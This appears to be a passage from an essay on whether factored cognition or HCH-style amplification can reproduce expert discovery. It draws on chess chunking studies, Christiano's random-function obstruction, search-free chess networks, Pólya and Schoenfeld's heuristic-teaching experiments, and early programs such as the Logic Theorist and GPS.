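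Chase and Simon's explanation was that players remember groups of pieces, or chunks, and that masters' chunks are larger. They timed the players and treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. He wasn't simply remembering famous games, since in a further test he recognised four of nine positions from a puzzle book but rebuilt those hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%).

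Chunks may also explain how masters find moves, because a familiar pattern brings to mind a move that suits it. Chase and Simon argued that years of practice replace slow, deliberate reasoning with fast perception, so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the process accurately. Simon later extended this to experts of every kind and argued that intuition is simply recognition.

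Later experiments corrected some of the details. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with random positions in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996). The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small, and most of the experiments had too few players to detect it reliably. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, someone with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board, compared with five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon also found, in *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), that experts who see several real positions in a row remember more than the original theory predicts. They proposed that some chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns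 with gaps for details that vary between games.

The small advantage on random boards matters for factored cognition because if masters could take in a position only as a whole, shuffling the pieces would leave them nothing to recognise. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from fields such as chess, music and programming, and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished results. Sala and Gobet concluded that experts rely partly on a large stock of small patterns, some of which turn up by chance in random material.

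None of the 28 samples was of mathematicians. The closest group was probably programmers, whose correlation was 0.36 when they recalled shuffled lines of code. Mathematicians may recognise a promising approach the way a chess master recognises a castled king, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What a short-lived worker can't learn

Chess players recognize patterns too fast to observe themselves doing it, which is why Chase and Simon had to infer the chunks from pauses. So even if expertise consists of small patterns that might each fit on a card with the move it suggests, players can't dictate the cards for workers to share.

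Dividing the board wouldn't work well either. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions they had shown the master. In 11 of these attacks, he had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk, often a queen and a rook. Those pieces can attack from the far side of the board, so a worker who saw only a quarter of it would often miss the threat. One worker could read the whole board, but a beginner who did so still wouldn't recognise what the master does.

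Harth calls a hidden mental step like this a primitive, a term he borrowed from another researcher. To adapt one of his examples, a programmer knows on sight that 2^10 is 1,024, while someone else has to keep doubling and may need several smaller steps to double 512. A professional chess player has primitives that give a sense of how promising an arrangement of pieces is.

Harth doubts that workers with little time can add much to the skills they start with, because new primitives come from talent and experience with a great many examples. Psychologists estimate that storing a new chunk takes 8 to 10 seconds, so a worker with 15 minutes could store about 100. A common estimate, which some critics think is too high, is that a chess master knows 50,000 chunks. Storing those would take at least 110 hours, even if the player never had to see a chunk twice. Simon and Chase estimate that a high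 level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice, or 40,000 shifts of 15 minutes.

In HCH those shifts don't accumulate, because every copy starts with the same memory. A copy can leave notes for the next one, but reading a description of a pattern doesn't enable anyone to recognise it at a glance.

### A brain that contains a random function

Christiano gave a formal example of a skill that amplification can never recover, and credited the argument to Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety. Suppose a person's brain contains a function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every finite sequence of bits, and a separate coin toss determined each value. She hears a sequence at one bit per second and then announces its value. Nobody can learn the value any other way. Suppose also that each of her copies works for at most N seconds.

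If N is 3, she has time for the two sequences of one bit, the four of two bits and the eight of three bits. Copies of her could write all 14 answers in a table, but the table wouldn't help with f(1011), which came from its own coin toss and is independent of the other answers. Splitting the sequence wouldn't help either, whether one copy took 10 and another 11, or one took 101 and passed on its answer. However many copies there are, their best guess is right half the time, while one person with four seconds would be right every time.

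Christiano calls this an obstruction. An obstruction divides the possible systems into two groups, so that amplifying a member of the first group never produces anything as good as a member of the second. The proof runs:

1. Let L be the set of all systems that somebody could build using a device that evaluates f on sequences of up to N bits.
2. Amplification combines a system from L with a person who has N seconds.
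3. The device can replace everything the person knows about f, because she has no time to hear a longer sequence.
4. The device is also enough to build the system she is consulting, so it is enough to build the combination.
5. The combination is therefore in L, and so is the result of every later round.
6. No system in L can evaluate f on N + 1 bits.

In the earlier search for a 16-step derivation, a shared notebook made up for the workers' lack of memory. A notebook doesn't help here, because the group has no calculation that would produce the missing answer.

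No real brain could store such a function, since with N = 900 there are about 10^271 sequences that are one bit too long. A brain has to produce its answers by some more compact mechanism, so in principle it might be possible to work out the long answers from the short ones. But this could still be too hard in practice. Cryptographers have methods that use a short secret key to generate answers which, as far as anyone knows, look random to anybody without the key or enormous computing power. Chess skill seems much less like this, since the same small patterns appear in many positions.

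Christiano thought the obstruction mattered only for some kinds of knowledge. If the function's values are arbitrary, any other random bits would do just as well. If they describe what the person cares about, an amplified system could still understand simpler facts, such as people's wish to stay in control of it, and learn the rest later. The obstruction is worrying when the function contains information about how to act effectively, perhaps by making accurate predictions, because a system without that information might lose out to one that had it.

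In a later discussion, Christiano added that he was willing to discard whatever an expert had learned from experience. He wanted amplification to produce a good method for learning from data, which could then learn from the same data as the expert. In chess, the question is then whether a system that started with only the rules and some game records could learn to play as well as a master.

This reply is weaker for mathematics, because a mathematician's sense of which lemma to try comes largely from years of working things out, and giving the system the same textbooks wouldn't replace that work. Christiano briefly mentioned logical knowledge that would take too much computation for amplification to learn. He grouped it with the knowledge he was willing to discard, but it may be most of what matters for finding proofs.

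His claim that people can distribute anything they can formalise is true of chess. The rules are exact, so a group without intuition could divide up the search for a good move. But the group would have to examine far more positions than a master does, and chess programs give some idea of how many.

### Chess networks that play without search

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero both use a neural network that looks at a position and returns two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. From each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

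Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, and P is the probability the network gave it. The search has visited the position N times and tried the move n times, and c controls how much it explores.

Suppose c = 1.5 and N = 100. A move with P = 0.5 that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.15, while a move with P = 0.1 that it has tried four times gets 0.3. The search will therefore try the less likely move next, unless that move's results so far are worse by more than 0.15. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's developers then train the network to match its probabilities to each move's share of the visits.

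This cycle resembles amplification and distillation. The search turns one hard question into hundreds of easier ones about single positions, and training teaches the network to predict the outcome in one step. But in chess nobody has to think of good subquestions, because the rules determine every legal move.

The trained networks play very well without any search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Leela's network with 191 million parameters. Its rating was 2374 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. These ratings come from games between programs.

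In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the judgements of Stockfish, a leading search program. The network is rated 2299 on the same scale. Its training data contained 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. The network can't have reached this rating by memorising positions, since only 14.7% of the test positions had appeared in training.

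Search still adds a lot of strength. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and an earlier Leela network with and without 400 searches per move. With search, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470 and Leela's from 2292 to 2858. By the Elo formula, Leela without search would score about 4% against Leela with search. The network that learned from Stockfish was also about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it.

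Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how the benefit grows with the amount of search. The network was much smaller, with 6.3 million parameters, and the ratings are on a different scale.

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137. A better network can also replace some search. When the newer Leela network looked one move ahead, its rating was almost the same as AlphaZero's with 400 searches, though the two figures come from separate tournaments.

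So training can compress much of a search into a single judgement, but not all of it. Harth's example of perfect chess was about an exhaustive search that no model could reproduce. These networks are consistent with that example, but they show that a model can become very strong without reproducing the whole search.

These results also bear on Christiano's willingness to discard an expert's experience. Braun's network started from random weights and used no human games. It reached these ratings after 2.5 days of training on eight graphics processors, during which it played 3.25 million games against itself and ran about 100 billion searches. Chess skill can therefore be recovered from the rules alone. But it was the model that gained the new primitives, over a training run far longer than any one worker's shift, and it doesn't give reasons for its moves.

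These networks' strength by human standards is less clear. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 in fast online games against people and 2299 against programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. Full programs with search have far higher ratings, though on another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

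### Looking inside a single judgement

A network's judgement can be partly explained. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke one of Leela's networks down into simpler features, such as one that responds to the opponent's knights. They studied a position in which White can give checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. By switching features off and watching the probabilities change, Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of one pawn.

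The judgement therefore has parts, and people can understand some of them. It still isn't easy to divide among workers, because the features are numbers inside a network and depend on each other in complicated ways. Lin and colleagues could also change any feature and rerun the network, which nobody can do with a chess master.

Miłosz and colleagues found that when the network got a puzzle wrong, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so trying out its first two choices would catch most of the mistakes. (A later section discusses schemes that use an undivided judgement only to propose answers.) Further training raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, but it didn't help the network find any solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

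## Classroom studies of whether discovery strategies can be taught

Chess masters can't write down the patterns they recognise, but some mathematicians have tried to write down how they search for proofs. The best-known attempt is George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945). If a novice can find proofs by following written advice, every worker in an HCH tree could read the same advice in a few minutes. If the advice only helps people who already know the subject well, it would help a worker with little context much less. Teachers have tried such advice on students for decades.

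### Pólya's advice applied to one problem

Pólya divided problem solving into four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back at the result. For the planning phase he collected heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. A solver can first try an easier related problem (an auxiliary problem), examine special cases (specialising), start from the conclusion and ask what would imply it (working backwards), or break the problem into parts and put them together differently (decomposing and recombining).

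Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, gave students the following problem. For positive numbers p, q, r and s, prove that

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / (pqrs) ≥ 16.

Pólya's heuristics can lead to a proof, but they leave a decision to the solver at almost every step:

1. Understand the problem. If all four numbers are 1, the left side is exactly 16. The solver has to think of trying 1, because trying 2 gives about 39, which suggests nothing.
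2. Specialise. Setting only q, r and s to 1 leaves 8(p² + 1)/p ≥ 16, or (p² + 1)/p ≥ 2. The solver could equally well set p = q and r = s. One student did that and got no further.
3. Find an auxiliary problem. A good one is to prove that (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2 for every positive x. The solver has to realise that the 16 must become a 2, since the one-variable version with 16 is false.
4. Decompose and recombine. The left side is a product of four factors like the one in step 3. The solver has to decide to cut it there, instead of multiplying out the top to get 16 terms.
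5. Work backwards. Multiplying (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2 by x and subtracting 2x gives (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which is always true. The solver has to choose those operations and recognise the square.
6. Carry out the plan. This means reversing step 5 for each variable and multiplying the four results, which is routine.
7. Look back. The same argument gives 2^n for n variables. The solver has to decide whether that is worth knowing.

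Someone who hasn't seen the other steps could do step 5 or 6. Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 to 4, where it is hard to tell good choices from bad ones. For example, multiplying out the numerator works for someone who knows that the average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, though it looks hopeless at first. The geometric mean of the 16 terms is pqrs, so their sum is at least 16pqrs.

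### Teaching the heuristics

Early attempts to teach heuristics were discouraging. Schoenfeld's review *Learning to think mathematically* describes studies from 1967 and 1973 in which students learned supposedly general heuristics but didn't transfer them to new areas. In other studies, students who used heuristics did only slightly better on tests. E. G. Begle, who surveyed the research in 1979, concluded that strategies often depended on the particular problem and student. He thought it far too simplistic to look for one or a few strategies that everybody should learn.

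Schoenfeld's experiment appeared in the same year. It had only seven participants, all advanced science or mathematics students at Berkeley, but he recorded each of them thinking aloud. Over two weeks they all worked on the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions. Schoenfeld also gave four of them, chosen at random, a list of five heuristics, with notes showing where each solution used one. Everyone took a five-problem test before the training and another afterwards, with up to 20 minutes per problem.

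The four trained students completely solved 4 of their 20 test problems before training and 13 afterwards. The three untrained students solved 5 of 15 both times. Every trained student improved more than any untrained one. If the training made no difference, this would happen about one time in 35. But the conditions favoured the trained group. The final test problems resembled the practice problems, and the trained students practised one heuristic per session and had the list of heuristics in front of them throughout the test.

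On the inequality, one trained student used the list as a checklist. He saw no useful diagram, no whole number n for an induction and no sensible contrapositive. When he reached "fewer variables", he found a proof within five minutes. A worker with written instructions would do much the same. Two other trained students also solved the problem. None of the untrained students did, though one nearly succeeded after noticing for herself that the practice solutions often reduced the number of variables.

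The easiest heuristic to teach had a visible cue, a whole number n in the problem. The list's advice for such problems was to try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and look for a pattern. All four trained students used this to work out how many subsets a set of n elements has. None of the untrained students tried small values of n, although they had seen four similar solutions and could later recite some of the practice problems almost word for word.

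Schoenfeld had no such success teaching students to establish subgoals, the heuristic closest to factored cognition. In one test problem, students had to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, which they could do by proving divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. Another problem was about ten people at a table, each of whom earns the average of their two neighbours' incomes. A useful subgoal is to show that the highest earner's neighbours earn just as much, but practice at splitting 6 into 2 and 3 doesn't help a solver find it. Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" is a label for a class of different skills, and that it had been naive to expect students to learn them from five practice problems.

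### Many narrow strategies under one name

Schoenfeld later argued that almost all of Pólya's heuristics are like this. Pólya described them well enough for people to recognise a strategy in use, but not in enough detail for a newcomer to carry it out. "Try special cases", for instance, covers at least three strategies:

- If the problem depends on a whole number n, try 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- If it concerns the roots of polynomials, try polynomials that factor easily.
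- If it concerns a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, try starting with 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how reversing the order of a polynomial's coefficients changes its roots. A polynomial in factored form is a useful example. (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) has roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and the reversed polynomial has roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root turns into its reciprocal. Working through n = 1, 2, 3 instead can waste a lot of time. Schoenfeld thought one could find a dozen more strategies under "special cases" alone. He also reported signs that students can learn strategies that are spelled out this carefully. Computer scientists had a similar complaint about Pólya's advice, which most of them admired but found too informal to program.

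This is fairly good news for factored cognition, because a narrow strategy with a visible cue fits on a card, and a worker can follow it without knowing much else. If 20 heuristics each covered a dozen strategies, there would be only 240 cards, compared with the 50,000 chunks sometimes attributed to a chess master. A separate worker could try each card. But many proofs need several good choices in a row, and 240 cards make about 3.3 billion sequences of four, so someone still has to decide which sequences to try.

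Teachers disagree about whether general strategies are worth teaching. Foster (2023), in *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, proposes explicitly teaching tactics that each apply to a narrow range of content. Sweller, Clark and Kirschner, in *Mathematical Ability Relies on Knowledge Too*, question the common assumption that people can learn general strategies. In 1989, Sweller and a colleague had argued that students fail on new problems mainly because they don't know the relevant type of problem or haven't practised the rules enough. Their argument prompted a reply, *The Case for Instruction in the Use of General Problem-Solving Strategies*.

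### Larger studies

Later studies are much larger, but most are about simpler mathematics. *The effectiveness of mathematical word problem-solving interventions among elementary schoolers* (Vessonen, Hellstrand and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 reports on 20,456 children. Teaching raised scores by 0.95 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical taught child ahead of about 83% of the comparison group. This effect is large, but it was larger on tests that the researchers had written themselves, and it varied with the quality of the study. The reports cover many kinds of teaching, and a typical problem is to work out how much money Camilla has left after spending $35 of her $58.

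*Exploring the Effectiveness of Word-Problem Strategy and Strategy Combinations* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching word problems across 52 studies of more than 6,900 children who had difficulty with mathematics. Metacognitive strategies, which children use to plan and monitor their own work, were among the least effective when taught alone. Every successful combination included both schema-based instruction, in which children learn to recognise types of problem, and lessons that moved from physical objects to pictures and then to symbols. Adding metacognitive strategies to these two brought some further benefit. For these children, at least, general advice seems to have worked mainly as a supplement to specific knowledge.

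*Learning Problem Decomposition-Recomposition with Data-driven Chunky Parsons Problems*, by Shabrina, Mostafavi and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the subject of proofs. It involved 145 university students learning to write formal logic proofs with a computer tutor. The researchers used an algorithm to cut earlier students' proofs into pieces, each of which establishes one subgoal. In one proof, a piece derives "not R" and another derives "R or not T", which together give "not T". During training, one group had to connect jumbled pieces into a complete proof. Another did the same with a short explanation of what each piece was for, and a control group saw only ordinary exercises and worked examples.

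| Group | Students | Average final score (out of 100) | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 69.3 | 66 minutes |
| Pieces without explanations | 50 | 68.2 | 90 minutes |
| Pieces with explanations | 45 | 73.5 | 82 minutes |

The differences in final scores were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The group with explanations improved significantly more from its starting scores than the control group. But it also trained for longer, and the groups didn't differ in how much they gained per minute. Students who had scored well before training gained about the same in every group.

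Most students, including those in the control group, already built their proofs in recognisable pieces, and 121 of the 145 did so at least once in the final test. The training didn't noticeably increase this, but students who had seen the explanations often completed the harder pieces faster or with fewer unnecessary steps. They had practised joining pieces taken from finished proofs, so the tutor had supplied the splits for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how students use a good split than about how they find one.

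### Deciding what to try and when to stop

Schoenfeld came to think that knowing a strategy matters little if the student doesn't decide to use it. He called the skill of making such decisions "control". TECFA's *Mathematical Problem Solving*, a summary of his theory, says control covers decisions about which knowledge and strategies to use and when. It lists control as one of four things a solver needs, along with mathematical knowledge, heuristics and suitable beliefs about mathematics.

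Schoenfeld collected more than a hundred videotapes of college and high-school students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. One pair spent the full 20 minutes on an approach and afterwards couldn't explain how it would have helped. He also recorded a mathematician working on a difficult problem, who spent more than half the time trying to understand it. The mathematician started with fewer of the necessary facts to hand than most of the students did. He thought of plenty of unpromising ideas, but dropped them quickly and solved the problem.

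In his problem-solving course, Schoenfeld walked around the room and asked students what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they had no answers, but by the end of the semester they were discussing the questions before he reached them. After the course, students stuck with their first idea whether or not it was working in fewer than 20% of attempts. One pair abandoned a bad assumption after a few minutes and a long calculation after eight and a half, then started again and found a solution. Schoenfeld doesn't describe a comparison group that took a different course, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

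Part of control is easy to delegate. In the 1979 experiment, students heard a reminder every five minutes to stop, look over their work and decide whether to continue. A clock could have given these reminders, yet the first one helped a trained student who had ignored her list and started on the same messy algebra as the untrained students. She looked at the list, chose "fewer variables" and soon had a proof. Two untrained students also heard the reminders but continued with the algebra past the third one.

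The decision itself is harder to delegate. A supervisor who asks "how does it help you?" has to judge the answer, which takes some understanding of the problem. Someone who told every student to abandon the algebra would also have stopped a student who was about to compare the average of the 16 terms with their geometric mean. Geiger (1995) reports the education researcher Edward Silver's suggestion that many of Pólya's heuristics work by reminding solvers of facts and procedures they already know. If so, the heuristics do little for a worker who doesn't know those facts and procedures.

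A study of two seventh-grade classes also suggests that control can't be fully separated from knowledge. Frank Lester and his colleagues spent about 16 hours over 12 weeks teaching the children to monitor their own work. They concluded that control develops alongside understanding of mathematical concepts, and that it is best taught within a specific subject.

A tree of workers could avoid some of these decisions by giving each approach to a different worker for a fixed time. For the inequality, five workers with one heuristic each might be enough, and none would need to know when to give up. But when a proof needs many choices in a row, the combinations multiply as they do with the cards, and a group that can't delegate control has to try far more of them.

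### From students to research mathematicians

Some of the students' failures matter less for factored cognition than for teaching. A student may forget to look at a list, but it is easy to make a worker consult one at every step. Changing students' habits took most of a semester, far longer than a 15-minute shift, but a person could take the course before being copied. Students also give up for reasons unrelated to ability. When Schoenfeld asked high-school students how long they would work on a problem before deciding it was impossible, the average answer was about 12 minutes.

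The students' successes may not carry over to research either. Schoenfeld chose his test problems to suit the heuristics on his list, and each had a short solution that he already knew. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether any familiar strategy will work, and may need months to find out. The recorded mathematician showed good control over a short problem, but we can't tell from that how well anybody judges a research project that has made no visible progress for a year.

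The narrow strategies also come from problems that people have already solved. Today one could write a card that recommends non-Euclidean geometry whenever transformations of the form (az + b)/(cz + d) appear, and a student could follow it. Poincaré had no such card because he discovered the connection himself, as he boarded an omnibus at Coutances.

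## Subgoals and means-ends analysis in early problem-solving programs

In the 1950s programmers began giving computers rules that each paired a visible cue with something to try. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote two programs that solved problems by turning them into smaller ones. Anyone can read the code and see where the smaller problems came from, which is impossible with a mathematician's thinking.

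### The Logic Theorist and a faster rival

The Logic Theorist (1956) looked for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of words like "not", "or" and "implies". It was tested on the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem. To prove "p implies r", for example, it might find an earlier theorem "p implies q", which left "q implies r" to prove. It put this subproblem on a list and later treated it in the same way.

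Newell, Simon and Shaw contrasted this with what they called the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. That method derives everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the theorem. They estimated that such a procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45 (if "P or Q" is false, then P is false), which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes.

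It proved 38 of the 52 theorems, and most of its failures happened because it ran out of time or memory. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

The logician Hao Wang thought that the British Museum algorithm was a poor standard of comparison. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, reported that his own program had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which went on reading input and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds. (The two programs ran on different computers, so the times aren't strictly comparable.) Its proof has four lines:

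1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
2. → not-P, P or Q
3. P → P or Q
4. P → P, Q

The arrow means that if everything to its left is true, then at least one item to its right is true. One rule moves a "not" statement to the other side and drops the "not", which gives lines 2 and 3. Another replaces "P or Q" on the right with P and Q as separate items. Line 4 has to hold because P is on both sides.

Some of Wang's rules replace one claim with two. For example, to prove "P exactly when Q", the program derives Q from P and P from Q. The new claims together are equivalent to the old one, so the program never has to go back and try another approach. If no letter appears on both sides of some claim at the end, the original statement is not a theorem, and that claim provides a counterexample.

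Finding a proof in propositional logic divides into small tasks. A worker given a single claim could apply the next rule without knowing where the claim came from. But each split can double the number of claims, so 30 splits in a row could produce about a billion.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Logic Theorist, and Wang acknowledged that people would say so. Davis (2011) points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that Wang's program wasn't designed to produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style. It also couldn't use theorems it had already proved, as mathematicians constantly do, and it never had to decide when to give up on an approach. Newell, Simon and Shaw were more interested in those problems than in the 52 theorems.

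Wang also wrote a program for the predicate calculus, which adds "for all" and "there exists". No method can decide all of its statements, but Wang was surprised to find that the more than 150 predicate-calculus theorems in *Principia* all belong to a part that a fairly simple method can decide. His unfinished program proved about 85% of them in an hour. This supports the objection that Dean and Naibo took most seriously, that the questions people ask may be much easier than the general problem, although these theorems were groundwork rather than open questions.

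### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Simon and Shaw's second program, the General Problem Solver or GPS, dates from 1957. They wanted one program to handle many kinds of task, so they separated the method from the facts about each task. The method is means-ends analysis, which compares what the solver has with what it wants and looks for an operation that reduces the difference. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes a version that works roughly like this:

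1. To transform A into B, compare them. If they are the same, stop. Otherwise pick a difference and make it a goal to reduce it.
2. To reduce a difference, look it up in a table of operations that affect it. Choose one that the program hasn't tried yet and that passes a quick test of whether it fits.
3. To apply an operation to A, check whether A has the form that the operation requires. If it does, carry out the operation. If it doesn't, make it a goal to reduce the difference between A and that form.
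4. Go back to step 1 with the new expression in place of A.

Newell's example is to transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The program needs only two rows of the table, which in simplified form are:

| Difference | Operations to try |
|---|---|
| Parts in the wrong order | Change "A or B" to "B or A"; change "A and B" to "B and A" |
| Wrong connective | Change "A implies B" to "not-A or B" |

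The program first finds that R is on the left but should be on the right. For this difference, the table lists rules that swap the parts. The rule for "or" doesn't fit, because the main connective is "and", but the next rule does, and gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". The left part now contains "implies" where the target has "or". The program uses the second row of the table and removes a double "not" to turn the left part into "P or Q". P and Q are still in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and finds no more differences.

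This took ten goals: four to transform one expression into another, three to reduce a difference and three to apply an operation. The program also had a ranking of differences by importance. After the first swap, it checked that the wrong connective was a less serious difference than the wrong order, and treated this as a sign of progress. The example is easy because every operation worked the first time.

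GPS resembles a tree of HCH workers in that Newell required every goal to come with enough information for the program to start work on it at any time. But a goal also included a history of what the program had already tried, and the program compared each new goal with all the earlier ones to avoid repeating work. GPS therefore had a shared record of earlier work, which the basic version of HCH lacks.

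### How much known subgoals save

Suppose b operations are available at every step and the solution takes d steps. A search that tries every sequence examines up to b^d of them. If the solver knows k − 1 intermediate states that divide the route into k equal stages, it can search each stage separately, and the total is about

k · b^(d/k).

With b = 10 and d = 12, the full search covers 10^12 sequences. Splitting it into three stages of four steps reduces this to 3 · 10^4, or 30,000 sequences, about 33 million times fewer. If the solver is given every state along the way, k is 12 and the total is 120.

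The saving is large enough to allow for many wrong guesses. A solver who doesn't know the two intermediate states could guess a pair, test it in at most 30,000 trials and, if it fails, guess another. This takes fewer trials than the full search if a correct pair is among the first 33 million guesses. A rule of thumb that narrows the choice to a few thousand pairs would therefore be extremely valuable, even if nearly all of those pairs were wrong. Without such a rule, the solver is back to the search without known midpoints described earlier.

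The formula also assumes that each stage is reachable from the one before it in four steps. A plausible lemma that is false, or as hard to prove as the theorem, fails this condition. Finally, work on a later stage must not undo an earlier one. This can't happen in the formula, because its intermediate states are complete descriptions. But in practice a subgoal usually specifies only part of the situation, such as where one object should be, so later work can undo it.

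### Subgoals that get in each other's way

The standard example, called the Sussman anomaly after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, uses three toy blocks. Block C is on top of A, and B is beside them on the table. The aim is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time.

The two obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". If the solver starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B on C immediately, but A is then under both of them. A program that redoes each subgoal it has undone needs five moves in the first case and seven in the second. A program that never undoes a finished subgoal cannot reach the goal. The best solution takes three moves: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B.

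One can describe that solution as having an extra subgoal, "C on the table", which comes first. Then each of the three subgoals takes one move and nothing needs undoing. But the problem doesn't mention C being on the table, just as Harth's exercise doesn't mention eigenvalues. A worker who received only "A on B" would do it correctly and still cause trouble for the worker assigned "B on C".

In the 1980s Richard Korf, another computer scientist, gave the condition a name. He called subgoals serialisable if the solver can achieve them in some order without ever disturbing one it has finished. The Tower of Hanoi is an example. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. If the player puts the largest disk in its final place first, it never has to move again, and the same is then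 true of the next largest. Starting with the smallest disk doesn't work, because it has to leave its final place to let the others through.

A solver who has put some pieces of a Rubik's Cube in place generally has to move them again to place the next one. Korf's program therefore looked for longer sequences of moves that place one more piece and return the finished ones to where they were. It found these sequences on its own, but it had to be given the order in which to place the pieces.

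Progress can also look like a step backwards. GPS worked on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. At one point in the shortest solution, four people are across and two have to row back. A solver that judges progress by how many people are across will tend to avoid that move.

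There is also no known fast general method for such problems. In the 1990s Tom Bylander studied planning problems in which a situation is described by true-or-false facts, and each action requires some facts to be true and changes others. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It remains PSPACE-complete even if each action depends on at most two facts and changes at most two. A worker could then check any single action by looking at no more than four facts, but unless P equals PSPACE, no method can always tell in polynomial time whether a plan exists.

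Some of this difficulty comes from the length of the plans. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, though the subgoals are obvious. Finding a plan is still NP-hard in general when the plan has to be short enough to check quickly. These results, like the earlier worst-case results, apply to a single solver as much as to a group.

### Who supplied the splits

While it ran, GPS set its own subgoals by looking them up in a table. People wrote that table, as well as the list of operations, the routine that detects differences, and the ranking of those differences. In the Tower of Hanoi, a ranking that puts the largest disk first contains most of the strategy.

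According to Newell, adding trigonometry to GPS would require new operations, a new table and a new ranking of differences, a routine of about 200 instructions to simplify expressions, and intimate knowledge of how GPS worked. He considered trigonometry an easy case because it is so similar to logic. He expected it to be much harder to describe chess or an unfamiliar puzzle in a form that suited the program's methods.

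Even with a good table, GPS could handle only small problems. According to a textbook summary on a Taylor & Francis page, it solved simple problems like the Towers of Hanoi but did not scale up because of combinatorial explosion. The table only lists operations that might reduce a difference, and when it lists several, the program has to try them in turn. Each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory, and the program had at most 16,000 words of working memory, enough for about 100 to 160 goals. If every goal led to ten more, the program would have over 1,000 goals within three levels. It could move old goals to slower storage, but that didn't reduce their number.

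These programs are therefore weak evidence that workers with little context can find proofs. They show that a few dozen well-chosen rules can guide a search without anyone understanding the whole, but the people who chose the rules understood the subject well. (Newer provers use trained models to suggest the subgoals.)

### The 1958 forecast

Simon and Newell expected much faster progress. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (quoted in Dean and Naibo). They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then. Neither had happened by 1968.

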